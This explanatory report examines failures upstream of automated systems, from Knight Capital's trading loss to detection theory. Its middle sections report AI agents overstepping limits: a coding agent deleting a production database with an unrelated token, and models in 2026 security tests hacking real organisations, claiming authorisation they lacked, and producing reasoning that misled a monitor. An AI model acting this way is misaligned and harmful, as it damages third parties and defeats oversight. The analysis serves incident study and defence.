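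Some interfaces report success when the work has failed. Railway, a cloud hosting company unrelated to trains, lets customers create a "volume", a unit of storage, through its API. In a post on Railway's user forum, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, mattijsdp reported that a request missing one required detail returned a new volume's name and creation time, but the volume did not appear anywhere.

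Finally, staff know rules that nobody has written down. In the same Meta pipeline, two configuration modes use different field names for one operation. If a programmer swaps them, the code still compiles but gives wrong output. Engineers used to learn this from each other.

### One customer record

An invented example shows how these problems combine. A building supplies wholesaler uses an AI agent to decide which orders to release on credit. One customer, a builder, has a credit limit of £10,000 and owes £3,000 on Sunday night. At 9 am on Monday the builder collects timber worth £6,000.

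The ledger posts Monday's invoices at 2 am on Tuesday, but the agent reads a copy of the ledger that another program makes at 1 am each day. The timber therefore doesn't appear in the copy until 1 am on Wednesday, 40 hours after the builder collected it.

On Tuesday afternoon the builder orders £5,000 worth of bricks. The agent reads a debt of £3,000, calculates that the builder can spend another £7,000, and releases the order. The builder really owes £9,000, so the order would take the debt to £14,000.

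| What the agent reads | What it concludes | The actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Balance: £3,000 | The builder can spend £7,000 more | The builder owes £9,000 |
| Status: H | A head-office account, as in the manual | "Hold". Staff have used the code this way for years |
| No linked accounts | The limit applies to this builder alone | Staff count a sister company's £4,000 against the same limit |
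| Order: accepted | The bricks are on their way | The order is in a queue, and the night run rejects it for a missing postcode |

The agent tells the builder to expect a delivery on Thursday. The order's rejection goes into a report that a clerk reads each morning, but the agent has no access to that report. If the agent looks for the order on Wednesday and finds nothing, it may place the order again.

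Every value in this example is well formed, and most are correct if the reader knows what they mean. An experienced clerk with the same data would have refused the order, because they would have known that the balance was a day behind and what "H" stood for. Even with the old balance, adding the sister company's debt would have taken the total to £12,000. When a company replaces the clerk with an agent, it loses this knowledge unless someone writes it down, much as a driverless railway loses the driver's view of the track.

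### Knight Capital: one flag with two meanings

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. The SEC's order, which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings, contains the fullest official account of how the router failed.

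SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. Let *Q* be the number of shares in a parent order and *F* the number that Knight had already bought or sold for it. Power Peg kept sending child orders while

*F* < *Q*

and stopped when the two were equal. A separate counting function kept *F* up to date.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code so they could use it for another application. They did not retest Power Peg, which no longer received the count after the move. For an order of 1,000 shares, *F* in effect stayed at zero however many shares Knight bought, so the stopping condition could never be met. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called Power Peg.

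In 2012 Knight wrote code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting on 1 August for small investors' orders. The code used a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, to identify the programme's orders. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and planned to delete Power Peg at the same time.

Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. A "yes" now triggered the new programme on seven servers but still triggered Power Peg on the eighth.

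### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 orders with the flag set and kept sending child orders for them. Over 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

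Another part of Knight's order handling system detected that the 212 orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. Similarly, on the Cambrian line, the correct data probably reached a server but went no further.

Knight only partly fits the definition of an upstream failure. Power Peg's rule for stopping was sound, and the missing count made it dangerous, much as missing conflict zones did in Hong Kong. But programmers had removed the count themselves, and Power Peg should not have been running at all. With perfect data, each order would have stopped at the right number of shares, although the wrong program would still have been handling it.

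Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails concerned other orders, for pre-market trading, but resulted from the same missed installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who knew that Knight had abandoned Power Peg in 2003 would have found the error very odd.

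Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. By the end, the unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. During heavy trading, the screen also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports.

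Knight's engineers then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. With SMARS still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began running Power Peg too. Going back to the previous version is often a safe response to a bad installation, but it failed here because incoming orders still used the flag's new meaning.

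### The checks Knight did not have

According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the loss by having a second technician do a simple check of the installation, or by retesting Power Peg in 2005. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have given broader protection, because it would have exposed the mismatch whatever the cause. Millions of orders were going out for 212 coming in, and an automatic stop could have halted them within seconds.

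Knight had a control on prices, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, as these were. In 2011, its staff had reviewed its controls to comply with a new SEC rule. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had responded just as narrowly to the test data incident. It restricted the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. These steps were reasonable, but they protected only the system that had failed. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the new rule, according to the SEC (2013).

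### PocketOS: what the agent guessed

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records, and it kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The two main accounts come from the two companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, from the day after the deletion, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, is Railway's reply.

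The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes separately from the production environment that serves customers. The agent found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's ID, and this deleted the production database.

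When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the volume's number was shared between environments and had not read Railway's documentation. Its instructions included rules never to guess and never to run destructive commands that the user had not requested.

An explanation like this is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model can write a convincing account afterwards whether or not it is accurate. The request is better evidence, because it specified a volume but no environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging.

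A copy of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* from ten days before the deletion distinguished a volume from a "volume instance", meaning the volume in a specific environment. The delete command applied to the volume and permanently removed all its data. The same page explained how to list a project's volumes and look up the details of each instance, so the agent could have tested its guess before acting on it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains whether the two environments shared this volume or the agent had picked the wrong volume.

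### Why the old interface did not ask

Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab calls this API route a legacy endpoint and explains that it had always carried out changes when an authenticated caller requested them.

That design suited the callers Railway had in mind, mostly scripts for installing and updating software. A programmer decides in advance when such a script may delete something, tests it, and then wants it to run without stopping to ask. People working by hand decide on the spot, so Railway put the delay on the website. The code for a June 2026 version of Railway's command-line program also includes a confirmation prompt and a two-factor login check for its volume commands.

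An AI agent decides what to do on the spot, as a person does, but can call the API directly, as a script does. Its actions were therefore not tested in advance, as a script's would be, or subject to the website's delay.

People could make the same mistake. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how another customer used the same command on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS lost its data, and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. The company therefore knew about the gap and had left customers to look it up in the documentation.

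After the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. This fixed the main problem but made the API's answers harder to interpret. In August 2026, meirelon described in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* how they had deleted a volume and received the answer "true". The volume was still on the list, so the customer concluded that the command had failed and repeated it several times. The first attempt had worked, and the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. The customer had sensibly used read-back, but nothing in the answer showed that the volume was only queued for deletion.

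### Where the backups were

Crane found that the backups had disappeared with the database. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A customer, tlonny, had already asked about this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, after realising that one slip while clearing out test volumes could destroy the production data and its backups together. Such backups help if someone damages the data inside a volume, but not if someone deletes the volume itself.

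The latest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect vehicles from car rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails, which survived because other companies held them.

Railway later recovered all the data. It also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, for events such as a fire in a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that the old API route also deleted the backups' records, so the backups looked unavailable on the website. To Crane, the missing entries indicated that the backups were gone, although at least one copy apparently still existed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still did not know whether Railway could recover anything.

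### False information and excessive permission

The PocketOS deletion required both an error by the agent and a token that let it act on that error. The agent would probably have left the volume alone if it had correctly identified the contents as production data. Even with the error, Railway would have refused the request if the token had covered only web domains.

But no tool gave the agent a false value, so this was not an upstream failure. Railway's API would presumably have described the volume correctly if the agent had queried it. Better data would have made no difference unless something also made the agent check it.

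Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one project or even one environment, but the page for creating tokens did not make this choice clear, and PocketOS's token covered the whole account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. Crane is still partly right, because the project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a caller can act but not what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to production, a token limited to production would presumably still have let a caller delete the database.

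Two incidents at Amazon involved these causes to different degrees. In March 2026, Amazon said that one recent fault on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. This is a clear case of false information, which the engineer could have checked, but Amazon blamed systems that let one engineer's mistake spread too widely. The extent of AI's role is disputed. Fortune (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them.

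The other incident, in December 2025, involved Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, and interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services in parts of mainland China. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026). Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a colleague's approval. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon has since made review by a colleague compulsory for access to production systems.

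| Case | What was false or missing | What the system allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The count of shares already traded | Unlimited orders with no automatic stop |
| PocketOS | Nothing false, but the agent did not check its guess | Immediate deletion, with a token meant for web domains |
| Amazon's shopping site | Advice based on an outdated wiki | One engineer's error with wide effects |
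| Amazon's cloud service | Nothing that Amazon has reported | Changes without a second person's approval |

The two causes call for different remedies. Let *p* be the chance that an agent acts on a false belief during a task, and *L* the damage it can then do. The expected loss over *n* tasks is

*n* × *p* × *L*

Better information reduces *p*, the chance of a mistake, and narrower permissions reduce *L*, the loss it causes. An agent that makes a mistake once in 1,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks a month will make about one mistake a month. That mistake might take a website offline for an hour if the agent's token only covers web domains, but it could delete the company's database if the token has the same permissions as PocketOS's.

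Reducing *L* is usually more dependable, since agents missed a large share of silent faults in the experiments on faulty tool results. But this has limits, because Knight's router had to be able to send orders, and an agent that approves credit must be able to approve some. For such work, a company can cap the amounts but still needs correct data. Overly broad access has continued to cause losses. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server.

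### What companies have found to work

The most detailed company evidence on supplying missing knowledge comes from Meta (2026). When its engineers first used AI agents on the data pipeline with the misleading labels, the agents did not produce useful changes quickly enough. The pipeline has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, and only 5 percent of its modules had structured guides.

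Meta then had more than 50 specialised agents read every file and write 59 short guides, which now cover all the modules. The guides also record more than 50 patterns that a newcomer would not expect. In preliminary tests, agents with the guides needed about 40 percent fewer tool calls per task, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta Built 50+ AI Agents to Solve Tribal Knowledge Lock-In*. This is good evidence that the agents spent less time searching, but the number of tool calls does not measure how often their changes were right. The guides could also contain errors, since agents wrote them from the code.

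Written guides also go out of date. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites work by Vasilopoulos that found outdated specifications to be the main cause of failure at large scale. Amazon's wiki is an example of the damage outdated guidance can do. Guides written for agents are another copy of a company's knowledge, and someone has to update them whenever the system changes.

Other companies send people to find out what nobody has written down. A "forward-deployed engineer" works inside a customer's organisation and turns a vague request into a working system. OpenAI set up a company for this kind of work in May 2026, with more than $4 billion in initial investment, according to *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026). The study examines whether AI agents could do the job. It takes a finished project in which an engineer built a system for querying a company database in plain language,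 and has 15 agents question a simulated customer about what the system must do. It then compares their findings with the real project's requirements. This tests how well the agents ask questions before acting, which the PocketOS agent did not do.

Railway responded by building an interface for agents. Its MCP server offers a fixed set of tools and issues tokens that soon expire, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file. The customer chooses which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", but this overstates the protection, because an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use. An agent that finds a token for the old API can also still use it, although a volume deleted that way can now be recovered within 48 hours.

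## Security tests in 2026: models told that a real network was a simulation

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted on a guess, and no tool had given it false data. In a series of security tests, however, the task prompts for Anthropic's Claude models falsely stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines four such incidents, the earliest from January 2026.

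### A false statement in the prompt

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic used these exercises, built by the company Irregular, to measure what its models could do before release, so it ran the models without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions. The incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and a research model that Anthropic used internally.

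Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. It covers three of the incidents and attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew that the machines had live internet access. The prompt described the network as Anthropic believed it to be, much as the printed list on the Cambrian line recorded the speed restrictions that should have been in force.

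The false statement was an upstream failure because it gave a wrong value to models that had no direct view of the network. Unlike a track circuit, however, a prompt supplies information only once, at the start. For hours afterwards, the models' tools worked properly and returned real evidence about the network. By contrast, the equipment that set the speed commands at Fort Totten had only the false report.

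A false statement should lose its influence as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose that after reading the prompt, a model puts the chance that the network is real at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Each new piece of evidence should multiply those odds by

P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | simulated)

If five independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely on a real network as in a simulation, the odds that the network is real rise to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 percent. Anthropic points out that designers of these exercises often include realistic details, so the likelihood ratio for each piece may be closer to 1 in practice. But if a model treats every realistic detail as a sign of an elaborate simulation, the ratio it uses never rises above 1, and no amount of this evidence can change its conclusion.

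### What the models found and what they concluded

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

The model had seen many signs that the network was real. When it found that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, it wrote in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the systems were staged. When automated security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

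Anthropic later showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1 percent that way. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, since the separate copies had not read the false prompt and Anthropic asked them directly whether the evidence was real. It does show that the model could recognise the evidence.

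In a replay experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it carried on with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. Telling the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

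The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It tested whether the network was real and got mixed results. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then entered a real organisation's system, which it took for a target meant for other contestants.

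Much later, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original stop may have been lucky.

After failing to find the flag in a fictional company's system, Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name. Its reasoning described a real website with real users, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network let it through. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. When Anthropic interrupted replays to ask whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it always admitted that it had none.

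The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the task, but a configuration error in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It eventually entered an outside organisation's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise. A signalling system that loses its data can keep trains at a red signal, but the agent's equivalent, ending the task, did not work.

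### Anthropic's judgement, and the question of concealment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

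It now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. The case for recklessness is stronger because the replays measured what Mythos 5 did after receiving better evidence, whereas researchers have to infer what a model believed to establish bias.

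Anthropic did not find that the models had tried to conceal evidence of their actions, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or worked with other agents. But a model that does not hide its actions can still give an incomplete account of its reasons. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

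Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19 percent of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, this text contained signs that the model was treating the network as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

Whether or not the model's reasoning was sincere, it misled another AI model. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The monitor had relied on the claim that the environment was simulated, so it was not an independent channel.

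### A fault in the set-up or in the model?

Some security specialists see these incidents mainly as failures of containment. Ross McKerchar had taken this view of an earlier OpenAI incident, and in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* he wrote that the lessons from Anthropic's incidents were the same. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The network was open, the prompt was false, and nobody had told the models which systems were in scope. One fictional company shared its name with a real one, one target switched itself off, and one model could not end its task. Anthropic itself believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

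The set-up does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, when the statement about a simulation could no longer have misled it about that. Similar behaviour also occurred without an accidental connection. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

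Training probably contributed too. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

Anthropic's experiments show that changing either the set-up or the model can change the outcome.

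| What stayed the same | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added an operator's note that access was prohibited | Activity against the company fell from about 69% of replays to none |
| The internal research model, after its target shut down | Offered a way to end the task without a penalty | It gave up in every replay |
| A simulated exercise with no solution within its scope | Used Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5 | Runs with severely harmful actions fell from 82% to 31% |

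The two explanations are compatible because the harm required both faults. A sealed network would have contained even Mythos 5, and a model that stopped when it found signs of a real company would have done much less harm on an open network. Dividing the blame by percentage makes little sense, since correcting either fault could have prevented most or all of the harm.

At the start of each run, the error lay entirely in the set-up, because the models had every reason to believe the prompt. As they collected contrary evidence, how they handled it mattered more. The set-up explains more of the Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model repeatedly tried to stop, than of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic both wrote the prompts and trained the models, so distinguishing errors in the set-up from errors by the models is useful to it mainly for deciding what to repair.

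The results for newer models are encouraging but uncertain. In one experiment, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

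### The same fault at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given the model internet access, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's blog post (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the hacked company's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these configuration errors with the OpenAI case, in which an agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

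Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a fictional company in the exercise again had the same name as a real one, and that internet access was again available by mistake. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google had known about the incidents since the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

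Google called the episode "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment and said the model had "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Gemini stopped, which was better than continuing as Opus 4.7 did, but it had already got in by then. Anthropic's replays are also a reason for caution, because they showed that a model that stopped once might usually have carried on.

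Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini incidents involved the same security issues as those at other laboratories. This is further evidence that the test set-up was at fault, because one supplier's error affected models from several companies. A source also told Axios, Sabin's publication, that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. The Cambrian line had a similar gap between the engineers in France who wrote the software requirements and the engineers in Spain who worked from them.

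### Changes to testing, and the response of regulators

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and later resumed them under new rules. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task can be solved, and state which systems are in scope (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A monitor should follow each run live and end it if the model goes outside that scope.

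Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network and leaves it open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and the model may use it to explain away what it sees.

However, instructions can lose their effect during a long run. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Some incidents lasted well over a thousand actions, so a rule in the opening prompt cannot replace isolation or live monitoring.

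Irregular told Sabin that it had fixed all known issues on its side. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic has expanded its own pre-release checks to include exercises with no permitted solution. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and employees for a separate investigation.

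In the United States, an August letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) about the Meta incident called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents. In October, the European Union's AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents.

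On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

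## How to detect a failure upstream of the model

A false report can look exactly like a true one, as the "clear" at Fort Totten did. Detecting such a report requires further information, and each kind reveals only some faults.

### Why one reading is not enough

Suppose a track circuit reports "clear" in two situations. In situation A, the track is empty and the circuit works. In situation B, a train is standing on the track and the circuit has failed. Let *D* be any test that receives only the report and returns "alarm" or "no alarm". Then

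*D*(report in A) = *D*("clear") = *D*(report in B)

The test therefore raises an alarm in both situations or in neither, however capable it is. Randomizing the test does not help, because a test that raises an alarm on 90 percent of false "clear" reports will also raise one on 90 percent of true ones.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend this argument to whole sequences of readings. A fault is undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings throughout while working normally, so more data helps only if it would differ between situations A and B. They focus mainly on attacks on power and water networks, but their equations also cover ordinary component failures.

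### The chance that a "clear" report is false

Even when a single report cannot show whether it is false, Bayes' rule gives the probability. Let *π* be the chance that the track is occupied before the report arrives, *m* the chance that the circuit reports an occupied track as clear, and *g* the chance that it reports an empty track as clear. After a "clear" report, the chance that the track is occupied is

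P(occupied | "clear") = *mπ* / (*mπ* + *g*(1 − *π*))

Suppose trains occupy the track 10 percent of the time. The circuit misses one train in 10,000 and reports an empty track correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that a "clear" report is false is then

(0.0001 × 0.1) / (0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 89,000. The table shows how the answer changes with the circuit and with what else the system knows.

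| Circuit | Other information | Chance that "clear" is false |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 train in 10,000 | None (*π* = 10%) | 1 in 89,000 |
| Always reports "clear" | None (*π* = 10%) | 10% |
| Misses 1 train in 10,000 | A train entered and probably has not left (*π* = 99%) | 1% |
| Misses half of all trains | A train entered and probably has not left (*π* = 99%) | 98% |

A circuit stuck on "clear" leaves the probability at its starting value of 10 percent, so its reports contain no information. If we know that a train has entered, a report from the good circuit is nearly 900 times more likely to be false, even though the circuit and its report are the same.

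An average failure rate can also mislead. A railway with thousands of good circuits and one stuck circuit has a very low average miss rate, but that average is not a useful estimate of the stuck circuit's miss rate.

### Memory and physical limits

A train cannot disappear from a track. If a circuit changes from "occupied" to "clear" and no neighbouring circuit has detected a train, at least one of the reports is false. The current reports alone would not reveal this, because an empty line is normal.

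Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish between static monitors, which check each moment's readings separately, and dynamic monitors, which also use how the system changes over time. In their model, a static monitor can never detect interference with the system's own behaviour, such as someone stealing water from a reservoir, if the sensors report the resulting state correctly. A dynamic monitor often can, in this case because the water level falls faster than the known flows explain.

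A computer can lose its memory in a restart, and false "occupied" reports can fill that memory with trains that do not exist, as happened on Metrorail's screens. A rule about movement may apply only in some cases, as Metrorail's 3-second rule did.

Business records have similar constraints. A warehouse's closing stock should equal its opening stock plus deliveries minus dispatches. If it opened with 120 drills, received 40 and sent out 30, it should have 130. A closing record of 13 would break this rule, so software can catch the missing digit. But the check only compares records with one another, so it would miss an unrecorded theft. If someone stole ten drills, the records would still add up to 130 while the shelf held 120.

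Some limits can be checked without any record of earlier values. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a database of crystals' optical properties from published papers. The symmetry of a crystal forces certain coefficients to be zero, so the software can reject a non-zero value even if only one paper reports it. In an audit of 112 values the software had accepted, 30 were defective. Simple checks, mainly these symmetry rules, would have caught 21 of the 30. The software missed them because it applied the symmetry rules to only one class of crystal.

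### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Many quantities have no absolute limit that a false reading would break, but a system can still predict roughly what a sensor should report. The residual is the difference between the reading *y* and the prediction *ŷ*:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

The system raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold *c*, that is, when |*r*| > *c*.

A water tank has a floor area of 50 square metres. Water flows in at 20 cubic metres an hour and out at 10, so the level should rise by 10/50 = 0.2 metres an hour. At noon the level is 3 metres and the level sensor freezes. By 12:45 the predicted level is 3.15 metres but the sensor still reports 3.00, so the residual is 3.00 − 3.15 = −0.15 metres.

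Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres when everything works. A common threshold is three standard deviations, here 0.15 metres, so the alarm comes after about 45 minutes. If the errors in normal operation are independent and follow a bell curve, about 0.27 percent of good readings will also exceed this threshold. With one reading a minute, that is about four false alarms a day.

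A threshold of five standard deviations, or 0.25 metres, would reduce false alarms to about one every three years. But suppose the computer starts a new prediction from the latest reading every hour, because small errors in the flow meters add up and make predictions less accurate over time. The residual from the frozen sensor would then never exceed 0.2 metres, which is too small to trigger an alarm.

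Restarting the prediction also lets slow drift go undetected. If a sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 metres an hour, the difference between its reading and the prediction stays below even the lower threshold, because each new prediction starts from the previous false reading. After a day the sensor is wrong by 2.4 metres and has not caused an alarm. This method also cannot detect a frozen sensor when inflow and outflow are equal, because a working sensor would report a constant level too.

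Manoj and colleagues used residuals to check measurements of crystals, where physical equations link several separately measured properties. They divided each residual by its uncertainty and treated a result above 3 as evidence of an error. This caught eight of ten realistic errors that they had introduced into measurements of two crystals. It also showed which value was wrong, since an error in one property breaks every equation that contains it and no others. The method still misses errors smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

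### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when a system can recover the truth from partly false readings. Designing one residual for each possible failure, as is usual, soon becomes impractical, since with 20 sensors there are 1,140 ways for exactly three to be wrong.

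Their model describes the real state at time *t* by a list of numbers *x*(*t*), and the readings of *p* sensors by *y*(*t*):

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes, and *C* describes what the sensors measure. The errors *e*(*t*) can be of any size, but they affect only a fixed, unknown set of at most *q* sensors.

Let *z* be the difference between two possible starting states. Some sensors would give different readings for the two states at some point, and others never would. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a system can always recover the true state from *T* sets of readings if and only if, for every non-zero *z*,

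|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*<sup>*T*−1</sup>*z*)| > 2*q*

Here "supp" means the set of sensors with a non-zero value, so the left side counts the sensors that can tell the two states apart. The factor of two is needed because, if only 2*q* sensors distinguish two states, *q* of them can be wrong and support the false state while the other *q* support the true one. The data then fits both states equally well, as with the track circuit.

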